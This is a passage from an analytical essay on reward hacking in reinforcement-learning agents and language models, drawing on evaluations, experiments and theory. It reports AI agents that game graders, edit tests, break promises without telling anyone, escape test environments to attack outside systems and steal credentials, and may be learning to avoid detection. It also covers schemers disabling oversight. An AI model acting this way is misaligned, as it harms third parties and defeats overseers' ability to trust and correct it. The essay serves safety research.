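| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
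| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longer tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as failures probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some tasks honestly if the exploit hadn't been there. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

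Rogero recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the evaluation.

### Differences between developers

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs the same tests on models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, gives these rates of reward hacking across 25 scenarios:

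| Model | Developer | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven best-ranked models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but the two highest rates belonged to closed models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't explain the difference.

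A single failure in 25 scenarios would be 4%, so a rate of 0.8% implies repeated attempts or partial scores. Chance is unlikely to explain rates that differ by a factor of nearly 80, although a small set of scenarios can still happen to favour one developer's models, for instance if that developer trained against similar exploits.

This spread is hard to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning makes language models cheat habitually, whatever else their developers do. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train leading models, and some of those models rarely game these tests. The spread is compatible with the weaker claim that nearly every grader has an exploit. A developer could get a low rate by repairing graders, penalising exploits or training the model more on following users' intentions, and the rates don't show which of these made the difference. They also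 don't show how much the models gamed their graders during training, before any correction.

Rankings from different tests don't always agree either, and a developer's models can do well on one set of scenarios but still game a task that offers a tempting enough exploit. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had found the least gaming in two Claude models and the most in Grok 4, and the tracker found much the same for their successors. Yet Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a coding suite that METR used. Rogero also cites an audit in which Cursor had a model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software repair benchmark. That model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

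OpenAI's models show how much the rate can change between versions or between tests. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of cheating METR had detected in June, and GPT-6.2 Astra had the tracker's lowest about five months later. OpenAI may have found ways to train the habit out. But METR had warned in its June evaluation that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection. It found it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more serious problems too. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell the two explanations apart, which tests on a finished model don't provide.

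## What else changes when an agent learns to game

An agent uses the same weights for everything it does, so learning to game one task could change its behaviour on others. For an agent that plays a single game, those other tasks are mostly other levels of that game. A language model that learns to cheat on programming tests also gives medical advice, writes emails and operates software, so the side effects could affect a much wider range of tasks.

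### A game agent on a changed level

The CoinRun experiments of Langosco and colleagues show most clearly how a game agent's learned behaviour carries over to new settings. The agent earned points only for reaching the coin, as intended, so nothing it learned in training was an exploit. But training updates work the same way whether the reward is right or wrong, so the results are a reasonable guide to how an exploit would carry over.

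The researchers trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, then moved the coin from its usual place at the far right.

An agent that ignores coins still collects many of them by running into them. *CoinRun* (2023) used the same amount of training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that always moved right, choosing at random whether to run, jump or drop, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

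To find out what the agent had learned instead, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going through, so it seems to have learned to move right, not to reach the wall. The agent's network also contained a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a coin on the screen made no noticeable difference to them. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so it is hard to say what "the agent's goal" was.

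In another of their games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

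Langosco and colleagues have a way to tell a misplaced goal from plain confusion, and it doesn't require the network to want anything. They take the agent's path $\tau$ and compare two explanations of it. Either the path came from something heading for a goal $R$, or it came from a device $d$, a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

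The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or rule is beforehand. If the reward is low and the first number is larger on average, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. In a test on constructed paths across a 20 by 20 grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. One that followed a memorised route and otherwise wandered at random got about 0.07. The method needs a list of possible goals, which is hard to write down for anything more complicated than a grid.

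More varied training reduced the problem. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The CoastRunners boat probably learned less that would carry over to new settings than the CoinRun agent did. Langosco and colleagues note that agents without varied training tend to memorise sequences of actions, which fail when the surroundings change. On a new course, the boat might crash or circle another group of similar-looking targets. It would not acquire a wider attitude to rules or to its designers, because its network converts pictures of a boat race into steering commands and nothing in its training required it to represent designers.

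### From one bad act to a bad character

Training a language model on a narrow bad behaviour can lead to broad bad behaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues recount an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world.

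*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can lead to emergent misalignment. It cites the same work, along with the older *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024), for the worry that a model might go as far as taking over its own reward process.

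Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment with the persona selection model, their view that post-training mostly refines the Assistant, one of the many characters a pretrained model can simulate. Each training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and the question to ask is what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. They put this in words, but we can write it as an update of the probability of each character $c$:

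$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 98% that the Assistant is a conscientious programmer and 2% that it is a malicious one. The conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of programs and the malicious one in 50%. A single insecure program raises the probability of malice to about 50%, and a second raises it to 98%. A malicious programmer is also more likely to want to hurt people, so the change also affects conversations unrelated to code. These numbers are invented, and real training needn't follow this calculation exactly.

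The same reasoning applies when the trained behavior isn't malicious. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also said that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

It also explains why inoculation prompting works. In this technique, developers train on the same insecure programs but change the prompts so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code, and the model does not become broadly misaligned. It still learns to write the code, but code written on request is little evidence of bad intentions. In our example, if the conscientious programmer complies with such a request 90% of the time and the malicious one 95%, ten insecure programs raise the probability of malice only from 2% to 3.4%.

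Marks and colleagues also draw on other kinds of evidence. Researchers have found internal features that are active when a model reads about sarcastic or secretive people, and artificially adding those features makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive. Models also learn facts about the Assistant from plain statements. One model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to play Pangolin, it responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

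The boat agent has no characters for the formula to choose between, so when it learns to circle, the circling isn't evidence about which character is acting. Language models differ in this respect, so we can't infer from the game cases whether a language model that learns to cheat will become worse in other ways.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the persona selection model is, even for language models, and they expect that the answer may change as training changes. They leave open whether some agency exists outside the Assistant and contrast two views. In one, the network has its own aims and only plays the Assistant. In the other, the network works like a simulation engine that computes what the Assistant would probably do, without preferring any outcome.

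Reinforcement learning might also give a language model gaming habits that don't depend on any character, much as it did with the boat-racing agent. A developer could then improve the Assistant's character without removing those habits.

### A reward-seeker that otherwise seemed aligned

In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that produced severe gaming without the general malice seen in the insecure-code models. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run whose developers made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

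The resulting model, called Hacker-Opus, did more than cheat on tests. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside system after describing it as real. It gave advice on building bioweapons when a grader seemed to favour it, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In its written reasoning, it showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score highly.

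But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations where it had no clear grader to satisfy, or where misbehaving would not have earned it a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or pursued reward beyond the current episode. Hacker-Opus fits what Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls a classic reward-seeker, an AI whose goal is high reward on the current episode.

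The copy of the model from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Comparing the model before and after training can't by itself separate the effect of learning exploits from the effect of more reinforcement learning in general. Wu and Tang's study of small models suggests a suitable control, which is a copy trained for just as long on repaired environments.

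The finding that the model seemed aligned elsewhere also warrants caution. The researchers warn that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural evaluations that Hacker-Opus is misaligned. A model that behaves well whenever good behaviour is likely to score well would pass most such evaluations.

A comment under the essay *RL creates split personas* (2026) describes a similar result from an appendix to an Anthropic risk report, published on 14 August 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026). According to the comment, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 on a broad range of reward hacks from production environments, and the model became very reward-seeking but did not develop emergent misalignment. This may well be the same experiment as Hacker-Opus or a close relative, so the two accounts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

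Both results fit poorly with the earlier finding of MacDiarmid and colleagues, although MacDiarmid and Wright worked on both that study and Hacker-Opus. Together, the three findings suggest that learning to hack can make a model worse in general but doesn't have to.

Defenders of the persona selection model could reply that Hacker-Opus does have a character, that of someone who will do anything for a good mark. They may be right, but this reply makes the model harder to test. Almost any behaviour fits some character, so the model explains little unless it predicts beforehand which character a given kind of training will select. The commenter who described the risk report was similarly unsure what the model would have predicted about grader-pleasing before anyone observed it.

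### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. By this definition, the CoastRunners boat was not a reward-seeker, because it collected reward without representing where it came from. A reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed models' beliefs about what the grader rewards.

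They used synthetic document finetuning to teach the model the grader's preference, because capable models often recognise a prompt as a test when it states that preference. The method works on the same principle as the Pangolin experiment. They had a language model write thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true, then trained the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on it.

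Most of their tests concern trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They compare two copies of a model:

1. The first copy trains on documents in which the grader wants single quotes and users want double quotes.
2. The second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies then write programs, and the researchers count how often each uses single quotes.

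The documents always give the grader and someone else opposing preferences because, in early experiments, a model that learned only about one party's preference tended to infer that the others shared it. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

Suppose the first copy uses single quotes at a rate of $p_1$ and the second at a rate of $p_2$. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between their log-odds:

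$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method nearly always identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The documents about graders could also have been a little more persuasive than the others. Such a bias would affect any single measurement, but it wouldn't explain a change between two stages of training if the documents stayed the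 same.

They then studied such a change in four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. The increase was clear in short Python tasks, but smaller and mixed in two of the four main evaluations, including one with realistic programming exercises.

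Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In a tool-using task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could then either keep the promise and fail the task or break it and succeed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after training on each set of documents.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
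|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The documents changed the odds by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the 87% measured afterward does not prove that the documents corrupted an honest model. The rate hardly changed when the checkpoint read that the leadership demanded honesty. Reading that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking its promise, so it was able to keep a promise when it had learned that the grader would approve.

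In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it without telling anyone.

All of these results come from a single training run of one family of models, on fairly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a model that showed no effect might not have absorbed its documents.

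### What learning one exploit did to other choices

The same method can measure a side effect of gaming itself. Redwood Research had trained copies of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, another open model, by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the unit test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these copies with the original models, again using documents about coding style that never mentioned the exploit.

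The average shift towards the grader's preference between list comprehensions and loops, two ways of building a list in Python, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have been less relevant to Kimi, a model from a different company.

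This result goes beyond anything in the game cases because learning to edit test files made the models more responsive to a grader's preference on an unrelated matter, which kind of loop to write. A narrow habit can't easily explain this, since writing a loop doesn't help edit a test file. General malice doesn't explain it either, because a malicious programmer has no reason to care which loop the grader prefers. But Højmark and colleagues didn't examine whether these models had also become malicious, so the result doesn't rule out a change of character alongside the reward-seeking.

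The nearest equivalent among game agents is in the Absent Supervisor environment, where agents trained from scratch took a forbidden short cut only when the supervisor was away. Like the language models, they acted on a sign of what would earn reward, but they had learned what that sign meant by losing points over many episodes in that one environment. The language models changed their behaviour after training on documents that described a grader, with no reward for the new style. To do this, an agent has to connect written descriptions with its own situation, which requires something like pretraining on text.

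### Split personas

*RL creates split personas* proposes that a model can learn different characters for different situations. Its author is quite confident that this view makes sense, but calls it "far from being proven" and presents no new experiments.

According to one argument, a model that earns reward by hacking in one environment becomes a little more inclined to hack in general, and more inclined to hack in similar situations. Training in other environments, which don't reward hacking, cancels the general change but leaves much of the specific one.

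A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the log-odds of hacking in a situation are the sum of a general term and a term for that kind of situation, and start at −4 everywhere, which is a probability of about 2%. Each update in a hackable environment adds 1 to the general term and 1 to the term for hackable environments. Each update in an ordinary environment subtracts 1 from the general term and 1 from the term for ordinary environments. After five updates of each kind, the general term is back where it started, but the model hacks 73% of the time in hackable environments and about 0.01% of the time in ordinary ones. In situations that resemble neither, it hacks about 2% of the time, as before. An evaluation that looks like an ordinary environment would show almost no hacking.

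On this view, a persona includes beliefs as well as values. In the essay's main example, Claude Mythos 5 was about to publish a malicious software package. The model reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the security certificates, which were genuine. If training sometimes rewards hacking and never penalises a model for attacking the real internet, then concluding that its surroundings are real can only reduce the model's reward. Training would then favour a model that always finds a reason to believe it is in a simulation, at least while it is working on a task.

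The essay suggests, with about 30% confidence, that talk of the grader may be another such excuse. A model with a well-behaved Assistant persona would rarely write that it is about to do something bad, so training can rarely reinforce that thought. It can more easily reinforce the claim that the grader wants the bad thing done. The commenter on the risk report thinks this is part of the explanation, but notes that reasoning about graders also seems to earn models more reward, which would be enough to make it more common.

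Split personas account well for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Suppose training rewards a model for answering in a single token whenever the word "banana" appears. The model will learn to do so, but the essay's author doubts that it imagines a grader with such odd tastes. The author admits that split personas are less helpful in explaining why models mention graders more often as training goes on. Another commenter doubts the comparison with triggers, because a trigger works at once, whereas hacking seems to build up gradually over a long and frustrating task.

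### How to tell the accounts apart

Supporters of these accounts haven't agreed on what each predicts, so the table gives what each most naturally implies about a model that has learned to hack its programming tests.

| Test | Generally bad character | Reward-seeker | Split personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation with no sign of grading | Behaves badly | Behaves normally | Behaves normally, unless it resembles hackable training |
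| A familiar coding task, after the model learns that the grader now punishes exploits | Still behaves badly | Stops using them | Mostly carries on |
| An unfamiliar kind of task, with a grader that clearly rewards harm | Behaves badly | Does the harm | Behaves normally |

Existing evidence partly covers the first two tests. Hacker-Opus behaved well where it had no clear grader, which is evidence against a generally bad character in that model, but not in the models MacDiarmid and colleagues studied. In the o3 experiments, which resemble the second test, behaviour followed the new belief about the grader. That favours reward-seeking over a fixed habit tied to the situation. A supporter of split personas could answer that the documents helped determine which persona the model adopted, so the best version of the test would change the grader's preference and keep every other cue the same.

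The third test would be the most informative. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model might satisfy graders in programming tasks and ignore them in ordinary conversation. Reward-seeking differs less from a split persona the more often it is limited to the training environments.

Inoculation prompting is only limited evidence for choosing between the accounts, because each can explain why it works. According to the persona selection model, it works because a requested exploit is no evidence of bad character. Højmark and colleagues argue instead that it narrows the gap between what the developer intends and what the grader rewards. They add that it only partly helps, and cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which such measures hid emergent misalignment behind particular triggers instead of removing it. In that case, the persona seems to have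 been split rather than reformed, since the misalignment still appears under those triggers.

The split-personas essay makes one prediction that developers could check. Anthropic reported that its most recent model stopped pursuing its evaluation goal when it realised that it was in a real environment. The essay suggests that this model had simply had less reinforcement learning than the others, and predicts that more of it, in hackable environments, would teach the model to mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. If the model still recognised real surroundings and stopped, that would count against the proposal. If it recognised them when asked directly but not in the middle of a task, that would considerably strengthen the proposal.

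The most direct way to isolate the effect of a persona would be to compare against a model without one, but such a control is hard to build for these tasks. A network with random weights can't write the programs that earn the reward, and any network that has learned to write them from human text has probably also learned to simulate the people who wrote that text.

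## The argument that training rewards winning whatever the character

Since nobody has a language model without a persona to use as a control, the case for applying the boat's lesson to language models rests largely on an argument about how training works. It has three premises:

1. Some way of gaming the task scores higher than doing the task as intended.
2. Training can reach that behaviour.
3. Each update depends on the score that an act received, not on the motive or character behind it.

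Training should therefore favour gaming, whatever character the model had at the start.

This argument could support the weak conclusion that training selects gaming behaviour, or the strong one that it selects a general drive for reward. Such a drive would lead a model to look for new exploits in tasks it has never seen.

### What the game agents can support

CoastRunners fits the first two premises, because circling outscored finishing the course and the agent learned to circle. A model can also learn an exploit that doesn't outscore the intended behaviour, if it rarely manages that behaviour. This happened with Wu and Tang's models, which learned to replace their tests.

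The game agents only partly support the third premise. The update formula has no term for motive, and it worked on the boat as it would on anything else. But the boat had no character that could resist the exploit or be changed by learning it. Its behavior shows that gaming can arise without a bad character, but not that a good character can't prevent it, which is what the argument requires.

The agents that Opryshko and colleagues pretrained are a slightly closer comparison, because they practised the intended behaviour first and still gamed their reward later. But a habit of pushing a box up a grid is not much like a character, because it includes no view about whether the bonus at the bottom is legitimate.

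### Cotra's training game

Cotra (2022) gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex, first to predict what happens next in many situations and then by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from human ratings. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this method eventually produces a model able to do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only the most obvious precautions. These assumptions simplify the analysis, and she doesn't claim they are all true.

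In Cotra's scenario, Alex learns that it is a model in training and what its raters like. The raters make systematic mistakes, so an honest answer sometimes scores lower than a dishonest one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra concludes that training would push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to its raters and knowingly disregarding their wishes whenever that earns more reward.

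She argues that the obvious remedies would change how Alex games its training but wouldn't stop it. If Magma hires more careful raters, Alex gains by exploiting the mistakes they still make. If Magma penalises Alex for misbehaving in artificial tests, Alex gains by working out when it is in a test. Honesty could at best get as much reward as gaming the training, and only if Alex never met a training situation where it could see that deceit would get more.

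Cotra identifies the strategy that scores highest, but training often stops short of the optimum. Suppose deceit earns one extra point in one task out of every thousand. An honest model then loses only 0.001 points per task on average, and only those rare tasks push it towards deceit. Training might teach it to deceive in tasks of that kind without teaching it to look for opportunities everywhere. Cotra considers whether training naturally favours honest strategies and replies that betting on this would be "dangerous and brittle". That is sensible advice for a developer, but it doesn't establish that training would produce a model that looks for opportunities to deceive in every task.

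Cotra also asks what would happen if Alex developed a sincere wish to help people. Acting on it openly would sometimes reduce Alex's reward, so training would weaken either the wish or its influence on Alex's behaviour. The wish could survive intact only if Alex acted exactly as a reward-maximiser would. But many other motives could produce the same behaviour, such as a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly, so Alex's high scores wouldn't show which motive it had. Cotra thinks a wish to help is more likely than a random goal, because it would have earned reward early on, when Alex knew little about its situation, but she sees no reason to expect such a wish by default.

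### Motives that earn the same reward

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris generalized the point about motives with their behavioral selection model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains it in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are whatever inside the network drives its choices. Some patterns lead to actions in training that make those same patterns more likely to survive into deployment. The behavioral selection model predicts that the surviving patterns will mostly be of this kind, and the post describes three families of them.

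| Family | What it aims for | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seekers | Reward, or influence on how the deployed model behaves, for its own sake | Find new ways to score well or keep that influence |
| Schemers | Some long-term goal that this influence would serve | Disable oversight or take power from people |
| Kludges | A collection of narrower aims that scored well in training, such as flattering users or storing test answers | Repeat familiar tricks, with little skill at unfamiliar strategies |

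All three families would game a task in training whenever training selected most strongly for gaming. The weak conclusion therefore holds for every family, but the strong one applies only to the fitness-seekers. According to a footnote, the families behave identically only if there is a single best behaviour. If two behaviours tie, as in Boat Race, different motives could produce different choices even during training.

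Training also cannot always separate motives within one family. Redwood Research describes a model that pursues the reward for a whole episode and another that pursues only the return from its current action. When a grader gives a single reward at the end, as is common for language models, these two quantities are equal at every step, so no amount of training with that grader would favour one motive over the other.

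Redwood Research suggests that simplicity may decide between motives if the rewards don't. A fitness-seeker needs one goal that applies everywhere, whereas a schemer also needs to reason that reward is worth pursuing only because it serves a later goal. If training never makes use of that extra step, it may disappear. This is a reason to expect fitness-seekers over schemers, but it applies less to kludges, and Redwood Research calls the emergence of fitness-seekers "far from certain". It also notes that a well-meaning character can come close to the highest score if developers use techniques such as inoculation prompting.

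The follow-up post concedes that a model might change its motives by reflecting on them, and that this reflection, rather than selection, could be the main influence on those motives. The behavioral selection model leaves out such reflection.

### An exploit that never appears

A good character could protect a model by making an exploit so unlikely that training never samples it. This is the most direct objection to the claim that training can reach the behaviour, and unlike most other objections, it would block even the weak conclusion.

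In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner illustrates the point with value iteration, an algorithm that works from a full description of the environment and passes value back from each state to its neighbours. If there were a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, value iteration would send the agent to fetch it. An agent that learns only from its own experience can avoid the drug by never trying it.

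Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. Tom Murphy's planner, which paused Tetris without having learned to do so, shows why the algorithm matters. Turner's point still applies to GRPO, a policy-gradient method.

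*RL creates split personas* proposes that a model with practically no chance of an obvious hack could still reach one, because training on milder shortcuts can raise the hack's probability before it ever appears. Suppose a serious exploit has a probability of one in a billion per rollout, and each of ten rounds of training on milder shortcuts doubles it. The probability is then about one in a million, so a run of nine million rollouts would contain about nine examples to reinforce. The essay presents this idea with less confidence than its main claim and offers no experiment to support it.

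In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner discusses an experiment that bears on this argument. Anthropic tried to nudge Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner takes the low rate as evidence that such systems aren't motivated to tamper with their reward. But that rate is high enough for training to discover tampering. If a run of nine million rollouts offered the same opportunity each time, tampering would occur about 2,200 times, giving training many instances to reinforce if tampering increased the reward.

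The objection is therefore strongest for extreme acts in models that have never done anything similar. It is weak for ordinary exploits, such as special cases for unit tests, which a pretrained model can already write.

### Reward without a desire for reward

Turner's main claim is that reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded act. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The processing that each press strengthens is probably about rubbish and bins, and need not involve the button. He asks why we should expect the robot to think about reward any more than about blue walls, if it was trained in a blue room.

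He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. He expects trained agents to have at most a weak, secondary interest in reward.

Turner also answers the argument from selection. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting other things. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching goals and reaching red objects. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, fits this description well.

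But this reply assumes that the different motives earn equal reward, and a loophole can make them unequal. When a model can pass its tests without solving the problem, one that cares only about the intended task scores lower than one that exploits the loophole. Training then selects against that motive, or at least against acting on it. It still doesn't favor a desire for reward in particular, because a model that simply likes to see tests pass would score just as well.

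Turner objects to the strong conclusion. His claim doesn't affect the weak one, because the boat gamed its score without any desire for reward. He agrees in the later essay, where he treats the gaming that people have observed in language models as a different phenomenon from the one he argued against.

He has since withdrawn one of his arguments against that conclusion. In 2022 he argued that a drive for reward would have to form early in reinforcement learning, when an agent doesn't yet know what reward is. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may produce thoughts about it that training can strengthen. The strong conclusion is therefore more plausible for language models than for the boat.

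### The same reward can teach different things

The claim that updates ignore motive is only partly true. In the policy-gradient formula, an act's advantage $(G-b)$ depends on the score alone. But the advantage multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which depends on how the network produced the act, so two networks that cheat equally often and receive the same reward can change in different ways.

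A toy model with two characters shows how. The model plays character $c$ with probability $P(c)$, and that character cheats with probability $h_c$. Suppose each character has one adjustable weight for how often it appears and another for how often it cheats. After a rewarded cheat, the gradients for these weights are

$$P(c \mid \text{cheat}) - P(c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(c \mid \text{cheat})\,(1-h_c).$$

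Suppose the model plays a conscientious programmer 95% of the time and an unscrupulous one 5% of the time. The table compares a prompt that doesn't mention a shortcut with one that allows it.

| | Shortcut not mentioned | Shortcut allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious programmer cheats | 1% | 60% |
| Unscrupulous programmer cheats | 60% | 60% |
| Unscrupulous programmer's share of all cheating | 76% | 5% |
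| Push towards playing the unscrupulous programmer | 0.71 | 0 |
| Push on the conscientious programmer to cheat | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Cheating becomes more common in both cases, as the weak conclusion predicts. Much of the update makes the model more unscrupulous when the prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, but when the prompt allows it, the balance of characters stays the same and the conscientious programmer learns to take permitted shortcuts. Real networks don't store characters in separate weights like this, but inoculation prompting seems to rely on the same difference.

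Marks and colleagues give an example in which an honest and a dishonest answer also have the same outward result. A developer wants a model to keep its instructions secret, and the model can either claim not to know them or say that it can't share them. A grader that checked only for leaks would reward both answers equally, but Marks and colleagues predict that training on the false answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They don't report an experiment on this case.

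So the model's starting character affects how often it tries an exploit and what else it learns when the exploit is rewarded. Training can still reinforce any exploit that appears, but because of these effects, we can't infer the model's disposition from a rise in gaming alone.

### From gaming to a general drive

Variety in training is the best reason to expect the strong conclusion. If a model trains on 80 hackable environments, as Hacker-Opus did, and each has a different loophole, training reinforces the trick for any one loophole in only one environment, but in all 80 it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow for this reason. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward more widely than any skill specific to one task, but he added that it would also select for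 doing the tasks. The boat agent trained on one game with one loophole, so it gives no evidence either way.

Varying the coin's position during training stopped the CoinRun agent from always running to the right, because doing so then scored badly. Varied training may not fix a competent reward-seeker, which scores as well as an agent that does the intended task when the grader is accurate, and better when the grader can be fooled.

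The most direct evidence that such a drive can grow comes from the o3 checkpoints, which sided with the grader more as training went on. Højmark and colleagues gave two of these checkpoints evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking. They reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at a grader in 39–42%. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader would reward an even one, and the model chose to satisfy the grader.

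That choice fits Turner's description of a reward optimiser, because the model gave up the task for the reward. But the researchers picked the transcript by hand, and a rate of about 40% on tests built to find the behaviour doesn't show that the model does this reliably. Their definition is also broader than his, because it covers both models that pursue reward for its own sake and models that pursue it to protect some other goal, so the measurements can't separate the fitness-seekers from the schemers in the behavioral selection model.

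In software tasks, it is also hard to separate the task from the reward. Commenters on Turner's later essay discuss a model that was supposed to make a program fast but instead overwrote the timer to return zero. One thinks this looks like pursuing the reward itself. Another compares the timer to a camera, which supplies information to the reward function but isn't part of it. A third suggests that o3 "wants" to solve the task, in a sense of "solve" that includes tampering with tests, but would not rewire its own reward if it could. On this view, reinforcement learning produces something between a set of tricks and a pure drive for reward, mostly in certain kinds of coding work.

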